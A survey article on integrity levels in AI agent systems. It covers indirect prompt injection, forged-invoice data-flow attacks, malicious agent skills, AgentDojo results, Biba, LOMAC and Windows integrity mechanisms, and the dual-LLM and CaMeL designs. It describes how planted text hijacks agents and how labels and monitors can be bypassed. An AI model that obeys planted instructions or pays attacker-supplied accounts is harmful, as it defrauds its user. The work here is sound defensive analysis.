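# Integrity levels between planning and acting components in AI agent systems

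## Agents that read untrusted text and hold privileged tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search the web, read a mailbox, edit a file or move money. Many useful agents read text written by strangers and also hold tools whose misuse would harm their owner. This combination is risky because a stranger could write text that changes what the agent does with its tools. In computer security, protecting a system against this kind of influence is called protecting its integrity. Long-established theory does this by ranking data and programs by how far an attacker could have shaped them, and restricting what low-ranked material may influence. Researchers now apply that theory to agents, often by splitting an agent into a part that plans and parts that act, and giving them different ranks.

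### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents run. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final reply. Every message has a role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the request, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for results. Before each query, the program converts the whole conversation into one string of text.

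A user types "Pay the Acme invoice in my inbox" to an agent with two tools, read_email and send_payment(recipient, amount). On the first pass, the model outputs a call to read_email, and the program adds the text of the message to the conversation. On the second pass, the model extracts an account number and an amount from that text and outputs a call to send_payment with those arguments. The program makes the payment, and on the third pass the model reports back to the user. The call to send_payment is a consequential action, meaning a tool call with effects worth protecting. Deleting a file and sending a message to an outsider are also consequential actions.

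This small agent uses a single model. Larger systems split the work between a planner, the component (usually a language model) that decides which tools or agents to call and in what order, and executors, which carry out the steps the planner assigns. A planner might ask a mail executor to find an invoice and return its details, then ask a payments executor to send the money. This split does not protect the system by itself. If the mail executor returns the email's text, or a summary that the email's author has influenced, that text enters the planner's context just as it would with a single model. Protecting the system requires limiting what executors can return to the planner, or what the planner may do after reading it.

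### Instructions planted in data

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Early attacks on language models relied on the attacker typing the prompt, but indirect injection does not require access to the agent. An attacker can put the instructions on a web page for a search assistant to retrieve, or email them to a mailbox that an assistant processes. Using the Bing Chat sidebar, Greshake and colleagues found that text on a page could steer the model even when the person viewing the page could not see that text. They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

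A model can mistake text in an email for an instruction even though developers train it to respect role markers, because a marker is only more text in the same stream. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model converts a token (a word or piece of a word) into the same vector of numbers whether it occurs in an instruction or in a document. The model therefore has to infer from context which it is processing, and it does this badly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking mainly by how a passage sounds, and much less by the role tag around it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2025) introduced a formal measure of how well models separate the two and a dataset for estimating it. No model in its tests did well, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either failed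 to help much or made the models less useful.

ASIDE changes the model itself to help it separate instructions from data. It applies a fixed rotation to the vectors of data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a document, and then trains the model on ordinary instruction-following examples. Across several open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this cut the average success rate of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. Even the 4.9% rate is far from a boundary that an attacker cannot cross.

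### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers tend to recognise this problem as similar to an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a surname, and a careless program pastes the field into the query it sends to its database. The standard fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with blanks in it, and the database parses the command's structure before the user's input goes into the blanks, so nothing in the input can become a command.

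Parameterised queries, the cure for SQL injection, depend on a parser. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that SQL has a grammar that distinguishes code from data, natural language has no such grammar, and training has taught the model to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection in the same way.

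Users also often want the agent to act on what it reads, a difficulty that a better model would not obviously remove. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where the planner must read the list to learn what to do. An invoice is a milder case, in which an outsider requests money and the user has asked the agent to pay. An agent that followed a rule such as "ignore everything in the email" could not pay the Acme bill.

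David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the traditional term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. He thinks that language models, unlike ordinary confused deputies, can't be fixed because they are inherently confusable, so designers should limit what a model can do when confused. He cites a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. This rule is nearly the same as Biba's integrity model.

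### Labels and the two-level scale

To apply such a rule, a system must record who could have influenced its data and components. An integrity level ranks how far data or a component can be trusted not to have been shaped by an attacker, and a label records that level on a value or context. Most work on agents uses two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Labels can also record confidentiality, which concerns who may learn a piece of information. Integrity and confidentiality vary independently. A public web page is untrusted, a company's internal database may be secret and trusted, and the Acme email is private to the user but untrusted, since anyone with the address could have written it.

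When a program combines values, it needs a label for the result, and it gets one by taking the join of the labels that went in. Write T ⊑ U to say that trusted data may flow into untrusted places, and ⊔ for the join, which is the lowest level at or above both inputs. Then

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

Any value derived from an untrusted input is therefore untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer-grained scheme that makes the reason easier to see. Its integrity labels list everyone who might have written to a value. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D another, any of the four could have influenced a text made from both, so the join of the two labels is their union. Confidentiality labels list permitted readers, and their join is the intersection. If the same two sets were lists of readers, only B and C could read the combined text.

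The label T rules out only one source of error, the attacker. It does not guarantee that the labeled data is true or safe. Costa and colleagues note that a model working entirely from trusted data can still misread the user or make a needless tool call.

Labels have no effect unless something checks them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about building these ideas into products, describes a policy engine that inspects the relevant labels before each tool call and then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. This engine is a reference monitor, an idea that Narisetty and colleagues trace to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). A reference monitor checks every access against a policy, and it must be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough for people to verify. The agent loop has a natural place for one, because the model can only request a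 call and the surrounding program has to run it. If an executor can reach the bank by a route that skips the check, the monitor is not always invoked. A second language model that judges whether each payment looks suspicious does not qualify either, because it is too large to verify and an attacker can inject instructions into it.

Costa and colleagues state the basic integrity policy exactly. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to make a call and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. A consequential call may go ahead only if

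ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

Under this rule, the user's request to the invoice agent is labelled T and the result of read_email is labelled U. The email result enters the conversation from which the model generates its payment request, so that request and both its arguments are also U, and the monitor refuses it. The rule is secure against an attacker's payment, but it also blocks the legitimate one. Much of the research on planners and executors is about how to allow the legitimate payment while still blocking the attacker's.

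### What the usual threat model trusts

Researchers in this field mostly make the same assumptions about the attacker. They trust the user's request, the system message, the planner's model and the code of the tools. They distrust emails, web pages, files and tool results in general. Narisetty and colleagues also distrust the outputs of other agents and anything stored in memory, while Costa and colleagues trust some tool results, such as those from a database that outsiders cannot write to. The attacker controls at least one untrusted source. Narisetty and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who also knows the design of the defence and can revise the attack against it, but cannot alter the model's weights or the monitor.

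Two of these assumptions, that user input and tool code can be trusted, are weaker than they look. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which an attacker's website adds a malicious prompt to text that a visitor copies. When the visitor pastes the text, the prompt gains a user's full authority. The assumption about tool code is weaker still. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for agent frameworks such as OpenClaw, whose users install add-on "skills" from an open community. One campaign planted over 1,000 malicious skills in the community's repository, and an audit of 42,447 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Labels on data do little against a malicious tool, which can do its damage inside a call that the monitor has approved.

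### Two attacks on the invoice

Even if the assumptions hold, an attacker who can only send email still has two quite different ways to steal from the user who wants Acme paid.

The attacker can add an instruction to the message telling the agent to make a second payment to another account. This is the basic form of indirect prompt injection. If it works, the agent makes a payment the user didn't ask for. The attack has then changed the agent's control flow, meaning which actions run, in what order and under what conditions.

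An attacker can also send an Acme invoice that would convince many human bookkeepers, with a false account number and no instructions in it. The agent reads one email and makes one payment, as the user asked, but the money goes to a thief. The attack doesn't change the control flow. It works through the data flow, meaning which values reach the arguments of those actions. Even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would be fooled, because the account number is data.

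A design that fixes the sequence of actions before the agent opens the email can block the added payment but still miss the false account number. To catch the false number, the system must also check where the `recipient` value came from and whether a more reliable source than the email confirms it. Qu and colleagues similarly distinguish between mistaking data for commands and letting values be used where their origin should rule them out. They also describe another danger, in which text influences an agent's judgement without giving it an instruction, as when a submitted paper includes praise for itself to influence an agent that reviews papers.

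### How AgentDojo measures attacks and usefulness

Most designs in this field report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and invented emails, messages or transactions. A user task is a legitimate request. One in the banking setting is to pay a bill stored in a file, which is close to the Acme case. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting and plants the attack in data that the agent will read while doing the user task.

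| Suite | User tasks | Injection goals, 2024 | Injection goals, later version | Pairs, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 35 | 949 |

The extra workspace goals involve bulk data theft. They came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the code whose additions were later merged into the original. The total number of goals varies slightly between papers; Costa and colleagues, for instance, count 36.

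Ordinary code scores each run by checking the state of the simulated world, such as whether money was sent and to whom. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

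Attack success rates need to be read alongside benign utility, because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o with no defence and measured an attack success rate of 57.7% and a benign utility of 83.0%. Adding a detector for injected prompts reduced attack success to 8.0%, but it also reduced benign utility to 41.5%.

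A ten-point gap between two defences in different papers may mean very little, because results also depend on the test setup. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's standard attack, a message insisting that the attacker's task come first, the June 2024 leaderboard figure is 47.7%. A year later, a reimplementation, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, measured 31.4% with a larger set of goals and different code around the model.

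The benchmark itself has flaws. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a case in which the injected text overwrites the bill the agent has to pay, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not finish the task. They also reduced attack success to zero by adding a single model that cleans each tool result before the agent reads it, and they took this as evidence that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Those attacks are fixed in advance, but a real attacker can adapt to the defence and try again. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends testing attacks over repeated attempts.

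AgentDojo also mostly covers one of the two attacks on the invoice. Its injection tasks are instructions to the agent, so readers can learn a good deal from its attack success rate about added payments, but almost nothing about a false account number on an otherwise ordinary bill.

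## Biba's integrity rules applied to a planner and its executors

The rule that stops the invoice agent from paying derives from Kenneth Biba's work in the 1970s for the US Air Force, which wanted a secure version of the Multics operating system for many users to share. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Biba explained that secrecy levels could not protect such a system against sabotage. For example, a database of transport routes might be safe for anyone to read, but it could be disastrous if the wrong person altered it, so no single secrecy level suits it. Biba therefore gave programs and files an integrity level as well, and worked out several policies for using it.

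### Three policies from 1977

The model has subjects, which are active, such as running programs, and objects, which hold information, such as files. The integrity level of x is il(x), and a higher level means more trust, so U < T on the two-level scale. The minimum of two levels here is the same as their join in the previous section. A subject observes an object when what it reads can affect what it does next. It modifies an object when it changes what a later reader would find there, and it invokes another subject when it asks it for a service. Biba counted running a program as observing it, since a subject gets its instructions by reading them. He counted invocation as a kind of modification, because a request changes the state of the subject that receives it.

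Biba's three main policies share two rules. A subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), a rule usually called "no write up". A subject s₁ may invoke s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁). The policies differ in how they treat observation.

| Policy | When s may observe o | Level of s afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Only if il(s) ≤ il(o) ("no read down") | Unchanged |
| Low-water mark | Always | min(il(s), il(o)) |
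| Ring | Always | Unchanged |

Strict integrity and the low-water mark give the same guarantee. Suppose information passes from object o₁ through subject s₁ into o₂, then through s₂ into o₃, and so on. Under strict integrity, each subject could read its source only if il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ), and could write to the next object only if il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ). Chaining these inequalities gives

il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(sₙ) ≤ il(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ il(o₁).

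Information can therefore never reach an object more trusted than the one it started from, however many programs handle it. The low-water mark policy ensures this by lowering a program's integrity level when it reads less trusted data, before it can write.

The ring policy does not provide this guarantee. It stops a low program from altering a high file directly, but a high program can read a corrupted file and spread the corruption itself. Biba made the high program responsible for validating whatever it read.

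Biba recommended strict integrity for users' programs. He wrote that the low-water mark had "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program could read one lower-integrity file and lose the ability to change the files it needed to, and the only remedy was to restart it. Strict integrity blocks the read, so the program can continue without the file. Where that was too cumbersome, Biba suggested the ring policy. Where the threat was low, he described an audit version that blocks nothing but records the lowest level of information that could have affected each file.

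### The model's rules on each channel

In an agent, the planner and the executors are subjects and the email is an object. A tool that moves money can be treated as a subject that others invoke. The user's request and send_payment have integrity level T, the email has level U, and the planner starts at T.

| Channel | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request to planner | Allows | Allows | Allows |
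| Planner's task to executor | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Email to executor | Allows only if the executor is U | Allows, and lowers the executor to U | Allows, with no change of level |
| Result of a U executor to planner | Blocks | Allows, and lowers the planner to U | Allows, and the planner stays T |
| Executor to send_payment | Allows only if the executor is T | Blocks once the executor has read the email | Allows if the executor is T, whatever it has read |

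Sending tasks downwards causes no difficulty under any of the policies. A trusted planner may give work to an executor at either level. (The policies would also let the planner send the user's whole bank history to an untrusted executor, so secrets need a separate rule.)

A planner that asks an executor for something and waits for an answer is making a subroutine call. Biba treated the call and the return as two invocations, one in each direction. This requires both il(executor) ≤ il(planner) and il(planner) ≤ il(executor), so the two levels must be equal. On this reading, a T planner cannot make an ordinary call to a U executor under any of the three policies, including the permissive ring policy, because the return would violate the second condition.

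A designer can avoid the second invocation by having the executor leave its result in an untrusted object for the planner to read. The table is based on this arrangement. The planner can then use the result only if the observation rule allows it to read the object, and strict integrity does not. The ordinary agent loop applies no such rule and automatically appends every result to the conversation.

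### The invoice under each policy

Under strict integrity, the planner has a mail executor read the invoice. This executor runs at U, so it may open the email. It finds the account number and the amount, but it cannot return them to the planner or call send_payment itself, so Acme is not paid. The policy also blocks the email that asks for an added payment and the invoice with a false account number. If the user had typed the account number and amount into the request, the planner could have passed them to a payments executor at T without any component opening the inbox.

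The low-water mark rule lets the planner get one step further. The planner can collect the invoice details, but doing so lowers it to U, and it can then no longer invoke the payments executor. This also blocks unrelated payments. If the user next asks the planner to pay the rent and gives the landlord's account number in the request, it cannot do so. The planner can complete both the rent payment and the mail reading only if it pays the rent first.

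The ring policy lets the planner pay Acme. Because the planner stays at T after reading the email, the policy would also let it pay the false account number, or make the added payment if it followed the email's instruction. A mail executor at U still could not call send_payment directly, but it could cause a payment by influencing the planner. Biba's remedy was for the reading program to validate its input, and for someone to verify that it did so properly. A language-model planner would have to validate its input using the same judgement that prompt injection subverts.

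None of these policies lets the agent pay the real bill while refusing the forged one, because they rank information by its source and both bills arrive in the same inbox. To pay only the real one, the system needs a way to check a value and raise it from U to T, which is called endorsement. Biba's three policies have no rule for endorsement, although later models such as Clark and Wilson's do.

### Reading and privileged acting

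An obvious way to apply Biba to agents is to put the planner at T, put the executors at U and treat the line between them as the security boundary. But suppose a single executor, an accounts assistant, has access to both the mailbox and send_payment. Under strict integrity it may read the email only if

il(assistant) ≤ U,

and it may make the payment only if

T ≤ il(assistant).

No level satisfies both conditions. Neither condition depends on the planner's level, so keeping all outside text away from the planner does not help. An instruction in the invoice can take effect inside the assistant, which already has everything it needs to send the money. The useful boundary is therefore between reading untrusted content and taking privileged actions, which may not match the boundary between planning and execution.

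Several designs separate reading untrusted content from taking or authorising consequential actions. *Twin Agent* (2026) defines strict privilege separation as a split between a privileged agent that can take high-impact actions but cannot observe untrusted information, and a quarantined agent that can inspect that information but cannot take those actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the planner low privilege and the worker high privilege, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The planner reads the documents, web pages and emails, and can only propose consequential actions. The worker carries out the authorised ones and never reads the raw material. In *Lingering Authority* (2026), which concerns coding agents, the planner is untrusted because it reads repository files, issue reports and tool output. A separate arbiter decides which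 tools the planner may see and which of its requests may run.

Under these designs, a planner can safely be U only if something else decides whether its requests take effect. Otherwise it must be T, because choosing to invoke a payments executor is itself a privileged act.

Data still flows upward when the ranks are reversed. The high-privilege worker receives summaries or extracted fields, and the arbiter receives requests from an untrusted planner. Under Biba's minimum rule, a summary of an email is as untrusted as the email. Biba faced a similar problem with the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, which must accept calls from ordinary, untrusted programs. In the MITRE report, he proposed letting those programs call the kernel only through a few fixed entry points. The kernel would copy their arguments into its own protected memory and check them once on entry.

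This works well for a kernel because it has few operations and someone can specify what valid arguments look like. An arbiter for payments could check that the amount is a number below some limit and that the account number has the right format, but a false account number in the right format would still pass.

### LOMAC and the processes that lost their rights

Researchers tried these policies in operating systems long before anyone applied them to agents. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) described a module that added a two-level low-water mark policy to standard Linux kernels. The high level held system programs, libraries and configuration files, and the low level held users' files, downloads and the network. A process that read a low file or received data from the network fell to the low level and never rose again. It could then no longer alter high files or send signals to high processes, even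 if it had full administrator rights. LOMAC could not distinguish a process that had read bad data harmlessly from one that the data had taken over, so it lowered both. A monitor watching a language model cannot make this distinction either.

Fraser soon ran into the problem of returning results and described it in a mailing list post, *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)* (Fraser, 2000). In the post's example, an administrator uses one program to list the running processes and pipes its output into a second program that displays the list page by page. The first program reads low-integrity system information, drops to the low level and can no longer write to the high-level pipe, so the second program displays nothing. The mail executor under strict integrity has the same problem returning its results.

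Fraser solved this by treating the connected programs as a single subject, so that when one of them read low-integrity data, the level of all of them dropped. The list then appeared on the screen. This worked for a program that only had to display text, but in an agent, the same approach would lower the planner's level along with its mail executor's, so the planner would receive the invoice details but could no longer pay the invoice.

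Some programs could not work under the policy because their job required doing what it forbade. One changed the machine's network settings on instructions from a remote server. Another copied messages from low-level programs into the protected system log. Fraser put these on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never lowered. The list also included the program that administrators used to log in remotely and a tool for copying a downloaded file up to the high level, presumably after the administrator had inspected it. If an attacker took over a trusted program running at the high level, LOMAC would not stop it from damaging the rest of the system. Fraser considered this reliance on trusted programs one of the model's weaknesses, and thought that strict integrity shared it. An executor exempted from the rules because it must both read mail and send money would carry the same risk.

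An early version had a middle level for users' files and the internal network, which protected more of the system. But people had to run separate text editors for files at different levels and choose the right one each time, so Fraser left the middle level out of the later version. Having two levels was simpler but didn't protect low-level programs from one another. Similarly, in an agent with several untrusted executors, a hijacked one could tamper with the others' results.

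The two-level version caused little trouble in everyday use. Its checks added 3.1% to the time needed to build a Linux kernel. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to mention it. The scientist, who was using the machine only lightly, did not find out until Fraser brought it up 11 days later. LOMAC could go unnoticed partly because most users' work never required changing protected files. But an agent asked to act on its user's mail routinely has to read untrusted text and then do something privileged.

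Later designers relaxed the rule that a process's integrity level can only fall. DragonFly BSD's manual page for a LOMAC policy, *mac lomac.4*, describes auxiliary labels that let a program start at a lower level and still be able to raise itself again.

### Windows and the choice to allow reading down

Microsoft introduced integrity levels in Windows Vista but rejected the low-water mark. Most applications run at medium, administrative tasks at high, and Internet Explorer in protected mode at low. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that a program cannot modify an object above its own level, but it can read objects at lower levels without its own level dropping. This is close to Biba's ring policy. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* calls it "a form of the Biba model", even though it lacks the rule against reading down that most people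 associate with Biba.

Microsoft's objection to the low-water mark concerned files that a program already had open. If a high-integrity program opens several protected files and then reads an untrusted one, it drops to low integrity. Closing the protected files might break the program, but leaving them open would let other low-integrity programs tamper with it, now that it is at their level, and reach the files through it. Similarly, if an agent reads a hostile email after logging in to a bank, lowering its integrity label achieves little if the open session still works. Fraser dealt with most such cases by comparing levels at every access, not only when a file was opened. A monitor that checks every tool call does the same for an agent.

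Windows does lower the integrity level of some programs when they start. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, a new process normally gets the level of the process that launched it or that of the program file, whichever is lower. If a user saves a program from an email and runs it, it runs at the low level and can read the user's documents but not change them. Opening a downloaded document in a medium-level word processor does not lower the word processor's level. Microsoft assumes that programs built to handle untrusted data will run at a low level or verify the data first, but Windows does not enforce this.

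The Windows approach therefore depends on a difference between running a file and reading it. Malformed documents already blur this difference in ordinary software, and a language model nearly erases it because the model may take instructions from any text it reads. Biba treats execution as a form of observation, which fits language models better.

### One untrusted message lowers the whole context

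The low-water mark policy restricts a language model more than it restricted a Linux process. The model rereads the whole conversation at every step, so it has in effect observed everything in its context, and all its output after the first untrusted message is labeled U. This includes a payment that the user later requests explicitly.

Labelling each message separately does not solve this. In the MITRE report, Biba pointed out that a mechanism that can only control access to a whole file cannot enforce a policy about parts of it. A model's context is like that file, because the monitor can track which messages went into the model but not which of them produced a particular output. Someone could inspect an ordinary program's code and confirm that an account number read from a file ends up in one field and affects nothing else, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model.

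Linux processes also tend to be short-lived. A program that lists files can fall to the low level, print its output and exit, while the administrator's command shell stays high. An agent's conversation, by contrast, lasts for the whole task. The agent can return to the high level only by restarting, as Biba described for programs, and the fresh context discards whatever it learned from its reading.

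Executors are useful here because they can do the reading in separate contexts that the system then discards, which keeps the planner's context clean. The administrator's shell works similarly, but it does not need to interpret the file-listing program's output because the administrator reads it and types the next command. An agent could likewise show the invoice details to the user and wait for a new instruction, but this would return some of the work to the user.

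Keeping the planner's context clean still leaves a substantial cost, which Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured. Their planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and no tool output ever returns to it, so the planner never reads down. A checker then works through the plan and gives every value an integrity label I. It lets a value flow from a source to a destination only if

I(destination) ⊑ I(source),

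where, as in Biba's ordering, the lower level is the less trusted. This is his rule applied to individual values instead of whole programs.

Turning on information-flow checks reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but utility fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark in which agents carry results from one request to the next, utility fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute the losses mainly to plans in which the output of an untrusted tool feeds an action that requires higher integrity. Paying Acme from the details in its email is such a plan, so the integrity rule has to refuse the payment even if the planner never reads the email.

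### Looser rules under Biba's name

Other papers from 2026 cite Biba for less restrictive rules. Narisetty and colleagues state his model as two rules for agents: a subject that reads less trusted data must drop to that data's level, and a subject may not write to a higher level. They add endorsement from a trusted channel as the only way for a subject to rise again. They call the first rule "Simple Integrity", a name that usually refers to the ban on reading down, though they note that theirs is the low-water-mark version. Strict integrity stops an agent from opening the email at all, while the low-water-mark rule lets the agent open it but then prevents it from paying.

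In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose, but have not yet built, a protection layer for agents' memory. When an agent derives a new memory from old ones, such as a summary, the new memory gets the lowest authority of any of its inputs. They identify this rule with Biba's low-water mark. They also count the model itself as an input of the lowest authority, so anything it writes to memory stays untrusted until the owner approves it.

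When the model acts, however, their design is more permissive than Biba's. It checks where a tool call's arguments came from but not why the model made the call, because Hu and colleagues think no label can capture the model's reasoning. Biba's low-water mark would forbid the call because the model has read untrusted data. Under ClawMMU, a forged invoice could not supply the account number for a payment, but an injected instruction might still cause the model to pay the landlord twice, using an account number and amount that the user had approved. The design is stricter about permissions that the owner grants in advance, such as permission to pay the rent every month. These apply only if no untrusted content has entered the context. Otherwise, the owner must approve the specific payment.

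In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) cites the "Biba integrity principle" but lets an untrusted value drive an action if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action. For an account number, the two sources might be an internal registry and the bank. Louck reports no successful attacks across eight models and no loss of legitimate utility, a much better result than SPA's. But the legitimate tasks that depend on outside information come with the trusted confirmation the rule requires, so the result is weak evidence for how the rule would affect tasks without it.

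Under strict integrity, the payments executor can also fetch the account number from a registry, if one holds it, and ignore the number in the email. No untrusted value then has to move to a higher integrity level. This would prevent a payment to the false account number on the Acme invoice. The amount due is harder to handle this way because it may appear only in the invoice.

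## The dual-LLM design and CaMeL

A planner can use an email without reading it if another component handles the text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to do this for personal assistants that read their owner's mail and act on it. He expected the usual safeguard, in which the user approves every risky action, to fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. His alternative replaces the single model in the agent loop with two models and an ordinary program that runs them.

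### Two models and a controller

The privileged model is the planner. It takes requests from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The design assumes that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment". Willison (2025) explains this assumption in a later post, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, arguing that anyone who gets text into a model's prompt should be assumed to control everything the model then produces.

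The third part, the controller, is regular software. It exchanges messages with the user, runs the models, carries out tool calls and keeps the results in named variables. It must never pass the privileged model any free text that came from outside or from the quarantined model. The privileged model receives only the variables' names.

The Acme invoice would go through this system as follows.

1. The controller gives the privileged model the user's request, "Pay the Acme invoice in my inbox".
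2. The privileged model asks the controller to run read_email and store the result as $VAR1.
3. The controller runs the tool, stores the email's text and reports only that $VAR1 now has a value.
4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to find the account number in $VAR1, to be stored as $VAR2, and the amount due, to be stored as $VAR3.
5. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the two answers.
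6. The privileged model requests send_payment($VAR2, $VAR3).
7. The controller replaces the names with the stored values and makes the payment.

If the email also contains an instruction to make a second payment, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only output text. That text goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads, so the second payment is not made. In Biba's terms, the privileged model stays at T because it names the variable without observing its contents. Under strict integrity, Acme went unpaid because the mail executor could not return the invoice details to the planner. Here the details reach send_payment without passing through the planner.

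Willison allowed one exception to the rule about free text. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it on. The privileged model could then receive a label such as "invoice" or "reminder" for a message. An attacker might still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong category, but could not use it to send arbitrary text to the privileged model.

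### Limits that Willison stated

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it trusts user input. An attacker who tricks the user into pasting hostile text reaches the privileged model directly.

The user's screen is another weak point. The controller displays some of the quarantined model's output, such as a summary, and that text could persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website. Links and images make this easier because a web address can carry data. Displaying an image sends the data in its address without a click. Willison therefore wanted assistants to restrict links and images to approved sites.

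He also worried about complexity. Developers often chain models, feeding the output of one into the prompt of the next, and an injected instruction can survive several steps. If a feature added later passes any of this text to the privileged model, the separation fails. He expected assistants built this way to be harder to develop and worse to use. It is hard to tell from the original proposal how much worse, since Narisetty and colleagues list it as a design without reported measurements.

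### The account number that nobody checks

In step 6 above, the privileged model requests a payment of $VAR3 to $VAR2 without access to either value. If the email is a forged bill, the quarantined model can extract the account number correctly and still return the thief's. If $VAR1 holds the real bill along with other messages that mention Acme, an instruction hidden in one of them could make the quarantined model return a false number instead of the genuine one. In both cases the thief gets the money without changing the control flow.

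Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) pointed out this flaw. Willison (2025) says in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the flaw was new to him. In the DeepMind paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The planner has the quarantined model find both, so someone who can plant text in the notes can substitute another address and receive the document.

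The basic integrity policy from Costa and colleagues would block this payment because it requires both the decision to make a call and the call's arguments to be trusted. The dual-LLM design keeps the decision at T but does not check the labels of the account number and the amount, which are both U.

### How CaMeL runs a request

The DeepMind paper's answer is a system called CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". It keeps the privileged and quarantined models but has the privileged model write out the whole task as a program before any tool runs. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

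```python
email = read_email("Acme invoice")
bill = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the account number and the amount due",
    email,
    output_schema=Bill,
)
send_payment(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The privileged model writes a program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. The program calls the quarantined model like any other function, with a schema that defines what kind of answer it must return. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which DeepMind's researchers chose because language models already write Python well.

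A custom interpreter then runs the program. It parses the code into a tree and evaluates the tree piece by piece, so it can record which earlier values went into each new one. For example, it records that `bill` came from `email`.

The interpreter attaches what CaMeL calls capabilities to every value. These are closer to tags than to the capabilities of older security research, which are unforgeable tokens that grant access to something. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of a capability: Sources record where the value came from, and Readers record who may see it. These correspond to the integrity and confidentiality labels described earlier. Values from the user are trusted, while values from tools may be trusted, untrusted or a mixture. For example, a calendar event's description might be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.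 The user and the people invited to the event may read it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. A policy is a short Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their capabilities, and either allows the call or denies it with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce a policy for changing a password, which denies the call unless the new password came from a trusted source. A policy can also use the Readers tag, for instance to stop send_email from sending private data to someone not permitted to read it. This blocks the attack on Bob's document even when the substituted address looks ordinary.

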